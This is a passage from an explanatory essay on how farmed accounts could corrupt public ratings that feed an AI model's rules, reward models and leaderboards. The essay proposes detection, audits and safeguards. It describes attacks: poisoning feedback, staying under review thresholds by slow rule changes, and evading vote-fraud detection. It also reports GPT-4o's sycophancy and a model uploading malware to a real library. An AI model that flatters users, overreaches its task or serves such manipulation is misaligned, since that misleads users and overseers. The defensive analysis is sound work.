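1. Score the complete data again with the archived code, to check that this reproduces the published results.
2. Remove the suspect accounts' ratings and refit the whole model, including proposals whose status the site has locked.
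3. Recalculate every member's reputation against the corrected results.
4. Score all the proposals again with the corrected reputations, and repeat until the results stop changing.
5. Publish the differences and invite appeals.

The company has to refit the whole model because the farmed accounts' ratings helped determine where it placed other members and proposals, including ones the attacker wasn't targeting.

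Reputations need correcting because the attack made honest members look wrong. Suppose the rules site, like Community Notes, ignores raters who match the outcome on less than 66% of their valid ratings. A member with 65 matches out of 100 has no influence. If two of the mismatches arose because the member opposed proposals that farmed accounts pushed through, the corrected record is 67 out of 100. The member's ratings then count again on every other proposal they rated, which may change some of those results too.

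Ratings made after a note first gets a status normally don't count towards a contributor's record, but an older page of X's documentation, Community Notes' *contributor scores*, describes an exception. If a note later switches between "helpful" and "not helpful", every rating made before the latest switch counts. A correction that switches a note's status could therefore credit people who copied the false result or reacted to it. The rules site should keep the original cut-off times and change only the outcome it judges each rating against.

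The results should reflect uncertainty about which accounts are farmed. The company could run the correction twice, first without the accounts it has confirmed as farmed and then without all the accounts it suspects. A proposal that passes both times can stand, and one that fails both times should lose its status. If a proposal fails only when all the suspected accounts are removed, the cause may be the loss of honest ratings, so a random sample of members should decide. Even a few removals can have a large effect, as Nudo and colleagues found when removing just ten very active raters changed thousands of notes.

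The published list should give each proposal's old and new scores, the number of ratings removed and the kind of evidence involved, but it doesn't need to name anyone. Members can then see how many proposals a correction affected and whether it consistently favoured one camp.

The correction must include appeals, because some removed accounts will belong to honest people. The company should tell members what it thinks they did and have someone who did not handle the original case decide the appeal. It can say, for example, that an account shared a payment card with nine others without revealing how its detection software works. Attackers will appeal too, and some will be convincing, so the reviewer should rely on evidence of who controls the account rather than on how sincere the person sounds.

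When an appeal succeeds, the company should restore the member's ratings and reputation and rerun the correction. It can't recover the ratings the member would have cast while banned, so deciding appeals quickly helps the site as well as the member.

Recomputation has other limits. Nudo and colleagues note that people see most posts within about 72 hours, so restoring a note two months later does almost nothing for its intended readers. The attack may also have changed how honest people rated. Chuai and colleagues found that display alone brings a surge of ratings, so a proposal that farmed accounts pushed over the threshold will have collected extra honest ratings, and a good proposal that those accounts hid will have missed some. Deleting the farmed ratings leaves both distortions in the data. For important proposals, the company should discard the old vote and ask a new random sample to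 vote.

Some members will have left because their votes never seemed to matter, and correcting the score won't necessarily bring them back. The correction also won't withdraw advice the assistant has already given under the manufacturer rule. If the company has trained the assistant on that rule, it has to roll back or retrain the model too, which is much harder than changing a score.

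## What a successful attack would do to AI norms and how to limit it

On the rules site, any proposal that scores above 0.40 goes straight into the assistant's guidelines. Real developers connect public ratings to their AI norms much more loosely, so an attacker who corrupted the ratings would still have to get past the developer's staff.

### How far public ratings reach AI systems today

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company compared public opinion with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each prompt on a contested subject and explain their choices. A reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, researchers or software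 drafted changes to the Spec. OpenAI's staff reviewed the drafts, adopted some, and deferred or rejected others.

OpenAI also takes suggestions through feedback forms and reads public criticism. But staff from many departments approve the final updates, according to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

Anthropic also asked the public for principles, in the Polis experiment mentioned earlier. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how the company trained a new system on the resulting document of principles, or constitution. The constitution that now guides Anthropic's AI model Claude has different origins. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) credit Anthropic's staff, several Claude models and outside reviewers with contributing to it.

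Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) puts the number of these reviewers at more than a dozen. One of them, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, said Anthropic had been open that its constitution does not flow "from the governed", as a political constitution should. An article in Lawfare leaves open whether outsiders who examine the constitution will ever have real authority to amend it.

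Microsoft opened a six-week public consultation in September 2026 on a draft code of conduct for its models. It plans to train models on a revised version from 2027, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. A consultation with a closing date is vulnerable to mass campaigns like the one that hit the FCC, but reputation farming would do little to help an attacker influence it.

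None of these processes lets open ratings change a developer's written rules automatically or continuously. The closest thing to an always-on rating system in AI development is probably ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI has used these ratings as one of several training signals, but its staff decide when to release each updated model. A slow attack on AI norms through open ratings is therefore still a projection, based on cases that share some of its features.

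### When ratings change the written rules

OpenAI's survey would have been hard to manipulate because the company chose the participants and the prompts. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports data from the same participants, of whom an average of about 17 responded to each prompt. Suppose a firm had got 50 of its own people into the survey and OpenAI had assigned the prompts at random. On average, fewer than one of them would have responded to each prompt, and the chance of five or more responding to any given prompt would have been about one in 860.

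The rules site lets members choose what to rate, so it doesn't have this protection. Members also write the proposals, so an investigator at least has an author to question. OpenAI's participants didn't propose rules. In one of OpenAI's methods, software looked for patterns in participants' disagreements with the Spec, drafted changes, and kept the ones that brought the Spec closer to their rankings. If a company fed open ratings into such software, farmed accounts could get a rule drafted just by disagreeing consistently with the existing one.

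OpenAI acknowledges that it did not ask the participants whether its final proposals reflected their views. An open system would need this step even more. A random sample of members might agree with each ranking behind a proposed rule and still reject the rule when they see it written down.

An attack's effect on an AI system is easiest to see when published rules change. OpenAI argues that publishing rules limits change because it forces every change to be explicit. Readers can compare two versions of the Model Spec word by word, but they can't see which ratings led to a change. A company that uses open ratings should therefore record those ratings for each rule it changes.

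Restoring the old wording of the published rules takes minutes, but the assistant will keep following the altered rules until the company retrains the model or rolls it back. Anyone who audits only the text could be misled.

An attacker would probably target a default, which is how the model behaves unless told otherwise. OpenAI separates defaults from hard rules, which users and developers can't override, and says it is less likely to adopt public proposals that affect its higher-level rules. The manufacturer rule would be a default. It would affect every conversation about product risks in which the user didn't think to ask who made the product, even though it seems minor compared with a ban on helping people build weapons.

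### When ratings train the model

Ratings can change a model's behaviour without changing any written rule. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called the reward, can come from people's ratings.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using Community Notes ratings in this way to train models that write notes. In this method, which the paper calls reinforcement learning from community feedback, a reward model would learn to predict how different kinds of raters would respond to a draft. The reward would be the draft's expected agreement score, i_n, calculated from these predictions. Three of the nine authors work on Community Notes at X, but the paper reports no trained system. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) applies the idea to another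 kind of community feedback, citations of scientific papers.

A few farmed accounts can move the score that Li and colleagues propose as a reward, and using it that way could spread the effect well beyond the items those accounts rated. Selvam and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict a note's agreement score from its text alone, with moderate accuracy, and a reward model learns the same kind of pattern. If farmed restrictors always approve of answers that leave out manufacturers' names, the reward model will learn to associate such answers with restrictors' approval and will reward them, even in conversations about products that nobody on the site has rated.

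An attacker who submits misleading ratings to influence training is poisoning the feedback. An operator can easily underestimate this threat by looking at the attacker's share of all the data. Suppose the company collects a million honest ratings, of which 500 concern answers about manufacturers, and farmed accounts add 200 more on that subject:

Farmed share of all ratings: 200 / 1,000,200 ≈ 0.02%

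Farmed share of ratings on manufacturers: 200 / 700 ≈ 29%

The effect on the assistant depends on the training method, so it can't be worked out from the arithmetic alone. But the arithmetic does show that the company should measure concentration separately for each subject, especially those where someone stands to make money.

Li and colleagues also worry that a model learning from honest ratings might get good at writing notes that persuade raters without being accurate, which they call "helpfulness hacking", or settle on a bland style that offends nobody. Either outcome would make an attack harder to find, because raters would already be approving answers for reasons other than quality.

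### What happened to GPT-4o

The best evidence that user ratings can push a model away from its written norms is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which involved no attacker. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had not changed the Model Spec's guidance against sycophancy.

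According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

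OpenAI's review did not stop the update. The results of its standard behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

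This case is only partial evidence about a slow attack. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The bias also came from large numbers of real users with similar preferences. A few hundred farmed accounts would have far less influence on a model's general manner.

Attackers might not need much influence to change a narrow behaviour, though, and a narrow change would be harder to notice. Sycophancy showed up in many kinds of conversations within two days. If an assistant stopped naming manufacturers, most users would never know that an earlier version did.

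An attacker could also exploit the A/B test. OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward, so a model that has learned to please raters will tend to do well on them. If farmed accounts supply some of the ratings for both training and testing on the rules site, a corrupted model could look like an improvement.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery, which people may enjoy at first and regret later. It would do less against farmed accounts, since whoever controls them can keep reporting satisfaction for as long as necessary.

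A corrupted reward may also be harder to undo than a bad rule. OpenAI says it trains its models partly on ideal answers written by people or by existing models. If a company trains a new model on answers from a corrupted one, the new model can pick up the same habit even if it is never trained on the farmed ratings. The company would then have to delete the ratings and also find and replace the answers that the corrupted model wrote.

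### When ratings decide which model is better

A developer that never trains on public votes may still use them to decide which version of a model to release. On Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks AI models, users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that all major developers value such votes highly, and estimates how many dishonest votes would change the ranking.

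The researchers simulated an attack on a copy of the site's data, which held about 1.7 million real votes. The site hides the models' names until after the vote, but simple software could identify the target model from its writing more than 95% of the time in most cases. The simulated attacker then voted for or against the target whenever it appeared. Six of the eight possible one-place moves among the top five models took fewer than 1,000 votes, and the hardest took 3,125. Models near the bottom were easier to move because they had fewer real votes.

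Lifting the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes but about 206,000 interactions with the site, because the attacker also had to wait for the right models to come up. This gives a defender much more activity to notice. Without any defences, the attacker's main cost would have been about $440 to build the identification software. Chatbot Arena already had bot detection and worked with the researchers on further protections, including logins. It knew of no real attempt to manipulate its ranking.

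These numbers are far larger than the ten ratings that can move a note, mainly because each of the top five models already had between about 14,500 and 77,500 votes. The attack also required no reputation, since it relied on the volume of votes. But it is relevant to reputation farming because some attackers avoided detection by voting normally when the target wasn't involved. The researchers tested a defence that looks for users whose preferences differ from those of honest users. It caught attackers who cast those other votes at random, but missed those who followed the published ranking.

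The researchers could catch more users who copy the ranking by publishing a slightly altered version and looking for users who repeat its errors, but this would make the ranking less accurate for everyone else. A rating site could do the same with published scores. For AI norms, the harm seems to outweigh the benefit, because the public could no longer trust the figures that are supposed to show what it agreed on.

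Hiding the models' names would also do little against someone who wants to change a norm. An attacker who wants assistants to stop naming manufacturers doesn't have to know which model wrote an answer, only whether the answer names a manufacturer. Farmed accounts could vote for answers that don't, and any developer who uses the votes to choose between versions of a model would then be slightly more likely to choose one that leaves manufacturers' names out.

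A developer can instead score its models against criteria that the public has written. Hitzig and colleagues asked participants in OpenAI's survey to rate criteria for a good answer to each prompt, with the option of writing their own. When the researchers used these criteria to score new answers, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the participants' combined ranking on about three quarters of pairs.

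An open version of this method would need different weights. In the fuller of its two scoring methods, a criterion's influence is its average rating, from −10 to 10, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, its influence is 5 × 2 = 10. Only the participant who wrote a new criterion rates it, so a participant who gives their own criterion a 10 gets the same influence, 10 × 1 = 10. This is tolerable in a recruited survey where the researchers want to keep unusual views. On an open site, one farmed account could match the influence of 16 people, so each criterion should need a minimum number of ratings from other members before it counts.

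A company that has kept the votes can easily recalculate a corrupted comparison, but reversing the decision it made from that comparison is harder. By the time anyone finds the farmed votes, the company may have spent a year improving the version that won and stopped maintaining the one that lost.

### Harm that remains after the ratings are corrected

If the company adopts the manufacturer rule, it can truthfully report that its algorithm found support from people who usually disagree, which it could not say of a rule written by its staff. This apparent public backing makes the rule harder to criticise, and a manager who wants to remove it will seem to be overruling the public. If the fraud is discovered, members may also stop believing in the site's genuine agreements.

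OpenAI names legitimacy as a limitation of its own work, because people may find a process with many automated steps hard to interpret. A company can reduce this risk by describing its evidence modestly. Outsiders can check a claim like "half of the restrictors who chose to rate this proposal supported it", and it will do less damage if it is wrong than "the public supports this rule".

A successful attack makes honest members who opposed the result look unreliable, and it can also distort the software that judges a model. OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how its Model Spec Ranker interpreted the Spec. If farmed ratings were included in that kind of training, a ranker could interpret vague rules the way the attacker wanted, which would make the public and the rules appear to agree. An auditor should therefore keep an older judging model, trained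 before the suspicious ratings, and compare its verdicts with the current model's.

The assistant may even change what people sincerely think. Suppose everyone in the permissive camp likes the manufacturer rule but only 40% of restrictors do. Under the simplified scoring rule, it needs more than 48% of restrictors, so it would fail an honest vote. Farmed accounts get it adopted anyway. Members who use the assistant now hear less about which firms make risky products, and each quarter 2% of the restrictors who still oppose the rule stop seeing a reason to. After two years, the share of restrictors who support it is:

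1 − 0.60 × 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.49

The rule would now pass without any farmed ratings. The 2% figure is invented, and people also learn about products from the news, friends and other assistants, so the real effect might be much smaller or nonexistent. But if the effect did occur, removing the farmed accounts and holding a new vote would confirm the result those accounts had produced. The company could protect itself a little by asking some people who don't use its assistant, and by saving the reasons members gave before the rule took effect.

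### How small changes get past review

An attacker with patience doesn't have to win one large change. Suppose the assistant has 200 rules and the company orders a full review whenever an update alters more than 5% of them. Each quarter, farmed accounts get four different rules altered:

| Update | Rules altered since the last version | Rules altered since the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (2%) | 4 (2%) |
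| 2 | 4 (2%) | 8 (4%) |
| 3 | 4 (2%) | 12 (6%) |
| 8 | 4 (2%) | 32 (16%) |

Each update stays well below the 5% limit, but after two years 16% of the rules have changed. If the company compares each version with the original, the total change reaches the limit at the third update, after nine months and 12 changed rules. This ensures that somebody looks at all the changes together, but it doesn't show which ones came from the attacker, and honest changes count towards the total too.

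Counting how many rules have changed can still miss a large change made to one rule over several updates. For example, a rule might originally read "When discussing the health risks of a product, name its manufacturer." One update adds "if the user asks", the next adds "and the risk is well established", and a third adds "and a regulator has confirmed it". Each addition sounds careful, but together they mean that the assistant almost never names a manufacturer. The count would show one changed rule out of 200, or 0.5%. A reviewer has to compare the latest wording with the original, without the intermediate versions that make it look reasonable.

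Testing the assistant's behaviour against a fixed baseline catches some changes that nobody wrote down. The company could ask every version the same 1,000 questions about product risks and count how often it names the manufacturer. If the original does so about half the time, chance alone will typically make two versions differ by about 2.2 percentage points. A decline of one point per update would therefore be too small to distinguish from chance between consecutive versions, but after eight updates, the eight-point difference from the original would be very unlikely to come from chance.

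OpenAI has published test scenarios for the Model Spec that cover as many of its statements as possible with a small number of examples. They are well suited to finding a rule that a model doesn't follow or misapplies. They would probably miss a gradual shift on one subject, because measuring such a shift takes many questions.

OpenAI notes that its newer models score better partly because it tests older ones against more recent policies, though it considers this effect small. On a site under slow attack, the same effect could hide the whole problem, because each new model would comply better with the latest corrupted rules and scores would steadily improve. The company should therefore test each model against the original rules as well as the current ones.

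### Safeguards between ratings and rules

The company can wait, perhaps a month, before putting an approved proposal into effect. A delay gives people who received an offer for their account time to report it, and honest members time to notice a result they missed. It achieves very little if nobody uses the time, so the company should recalculate the score without the most influential ratings, investigate the accounts behind them, and try the rule on a test version of the assistant.

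It also needs some limit on how much ratings can change the rules in total. Under a strict maximum of, say, ten rule changes a year, a firm that dislikes a proposed safety rule could get ten trivial changes adopted by March and block everything else until January. It would be better if reaching the limit triggered a review, after which the company could continue making changes. The review should start with the rules that affect the same industry or subject, since an attacker's changes are more likely than honest ones to serve one interest.

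Independent confirmation is the most valuable of these safeguards, if it really is independent. A second check that relies on the same members' ratings as the first may add almost nothing. For important rules, the company could use a panel recruited from outside its membership or ask specialists to predict each rule's effects. It should also take expert unease seriously. After GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to block releases over such concerns even if user tests looked good.

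There should be some rules that raters can't change. Anthropic treats Claude's constitution as the final authority, so any other training or instruction should be consistent with it. The rules site could similarly keep a short list of protected rules, such as one against hiding known dangers from users, that would override anything members adopt. Changing the list would take a separate and much slower procedure. The list might block the manufacturer rule, but only if someone recognises that the two conflict.

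An AI assistant can break a rule even when the rule's wording is protected. Harvard Gazette describes a case in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was working on a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library. This arguably broke one of the hard constraints in its constitution. The company behind the rules site would therefore have to keep testing whether its assistant follows the protected rules, even when the text has not changed.

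OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day because it still had the previous version, which was only a few days out of date. After a two-year attack, restoring the original assistant would also discard two years of honest improvements, so a company should keep the rules, the ratings behind them, the reward model and the training data for each version. It can then remove the corrupted parts and retrain the current assistant. It should rehearse this at least once before an attack, when missing files are much easier to replace.

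A company can't control copies of its data that other people hold. OpenAI published its survey data so that other researchers could use them, which is valuable for the same reasons that X's public ratings are. But if a company later finds farmed ratings in a published dataset, other developers may already have trained on them. Numbered releases and a public list of corrections would at least let those developers identify what to remove.

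### Genuine moral change

All of these safeguards favour the company's original rules, which may be wrong. A small group at one firm usually wrote them. In an interview for W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, Amanda Askell, the main author of Claude's constitution, said she hoped to consult many more religious and political groups. She mentioned a criticism that Claude "tiptoes around religion" when talking with people about grief, although many religious people would find it helpful to hear that their tradition might matter. She was sure that she and her colleagues were missing other things.

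If the rules site had a gap like this, members from both camps might agree within a week on how to fix it. A month's delay, a comparison with the original rules and a panel would then leave grieving users with worse answers for no good reason. Slow change also harms people, most likely those in groups that the original rule-writers overlooked. The comparison with the original rules is a particular problem, because a real moral improvement and a successful attack both move the rules away from the original.

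The level of proof can vary with the stakes. Let p be the chance that a proposal's support is genuine, b the good it would then do each week, and h the harm it would do each week if the support is farmed. A delay of w weeks exposes a farmed proposal with probability d, and without the delay a farmed rule would stay in force for L weeks. Leaving out smaller effects, waiting is worthwhile if:

(1 − p) · d · h · L > p · b · w

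Suppose 95% of proposals are genuine, a four-week delay exposes half of the farmed ones, and a farmed rule would otherwise last a year. The left side is 0.05 × 0.5 × 52 × h = 1.3h, and the right side is 0.95 × 4 × b = 3.8b. The delay is worthwhile if the harm from a farmed version is more than about three times the good from a genuine one. A new default about mentioning religion to grieving users is probably below that threshold, since users can tell the assistant if they don't want it. A rule that stops the assistant from warning about a drug's side effects is far above it.

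For proposals below the line, the company could adopt the change at once and let it expire after 90 days unless a random sample of members confirms it. Users would get improvements immediately, and an attacker would get at most 90 days from a rule that can do limited harm. Temporary adoption suits written rules better than training, because the effects of training can't be set to expire on a given date.

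The company still has to decide how high the stakes of each proposal are, and attackers will write theirs to look harmless. The manufacturer rule could look like a minor question of fairness. The company should consider who would gain if the rule were adopted dishonestly and what users would no longer find out, and it should let members challenge the classification. If a few patients object that a "minor" change would hide the name of the firm that made their medicine, that should be enough to move the proposal to the slower procedure, though not to defeat it.
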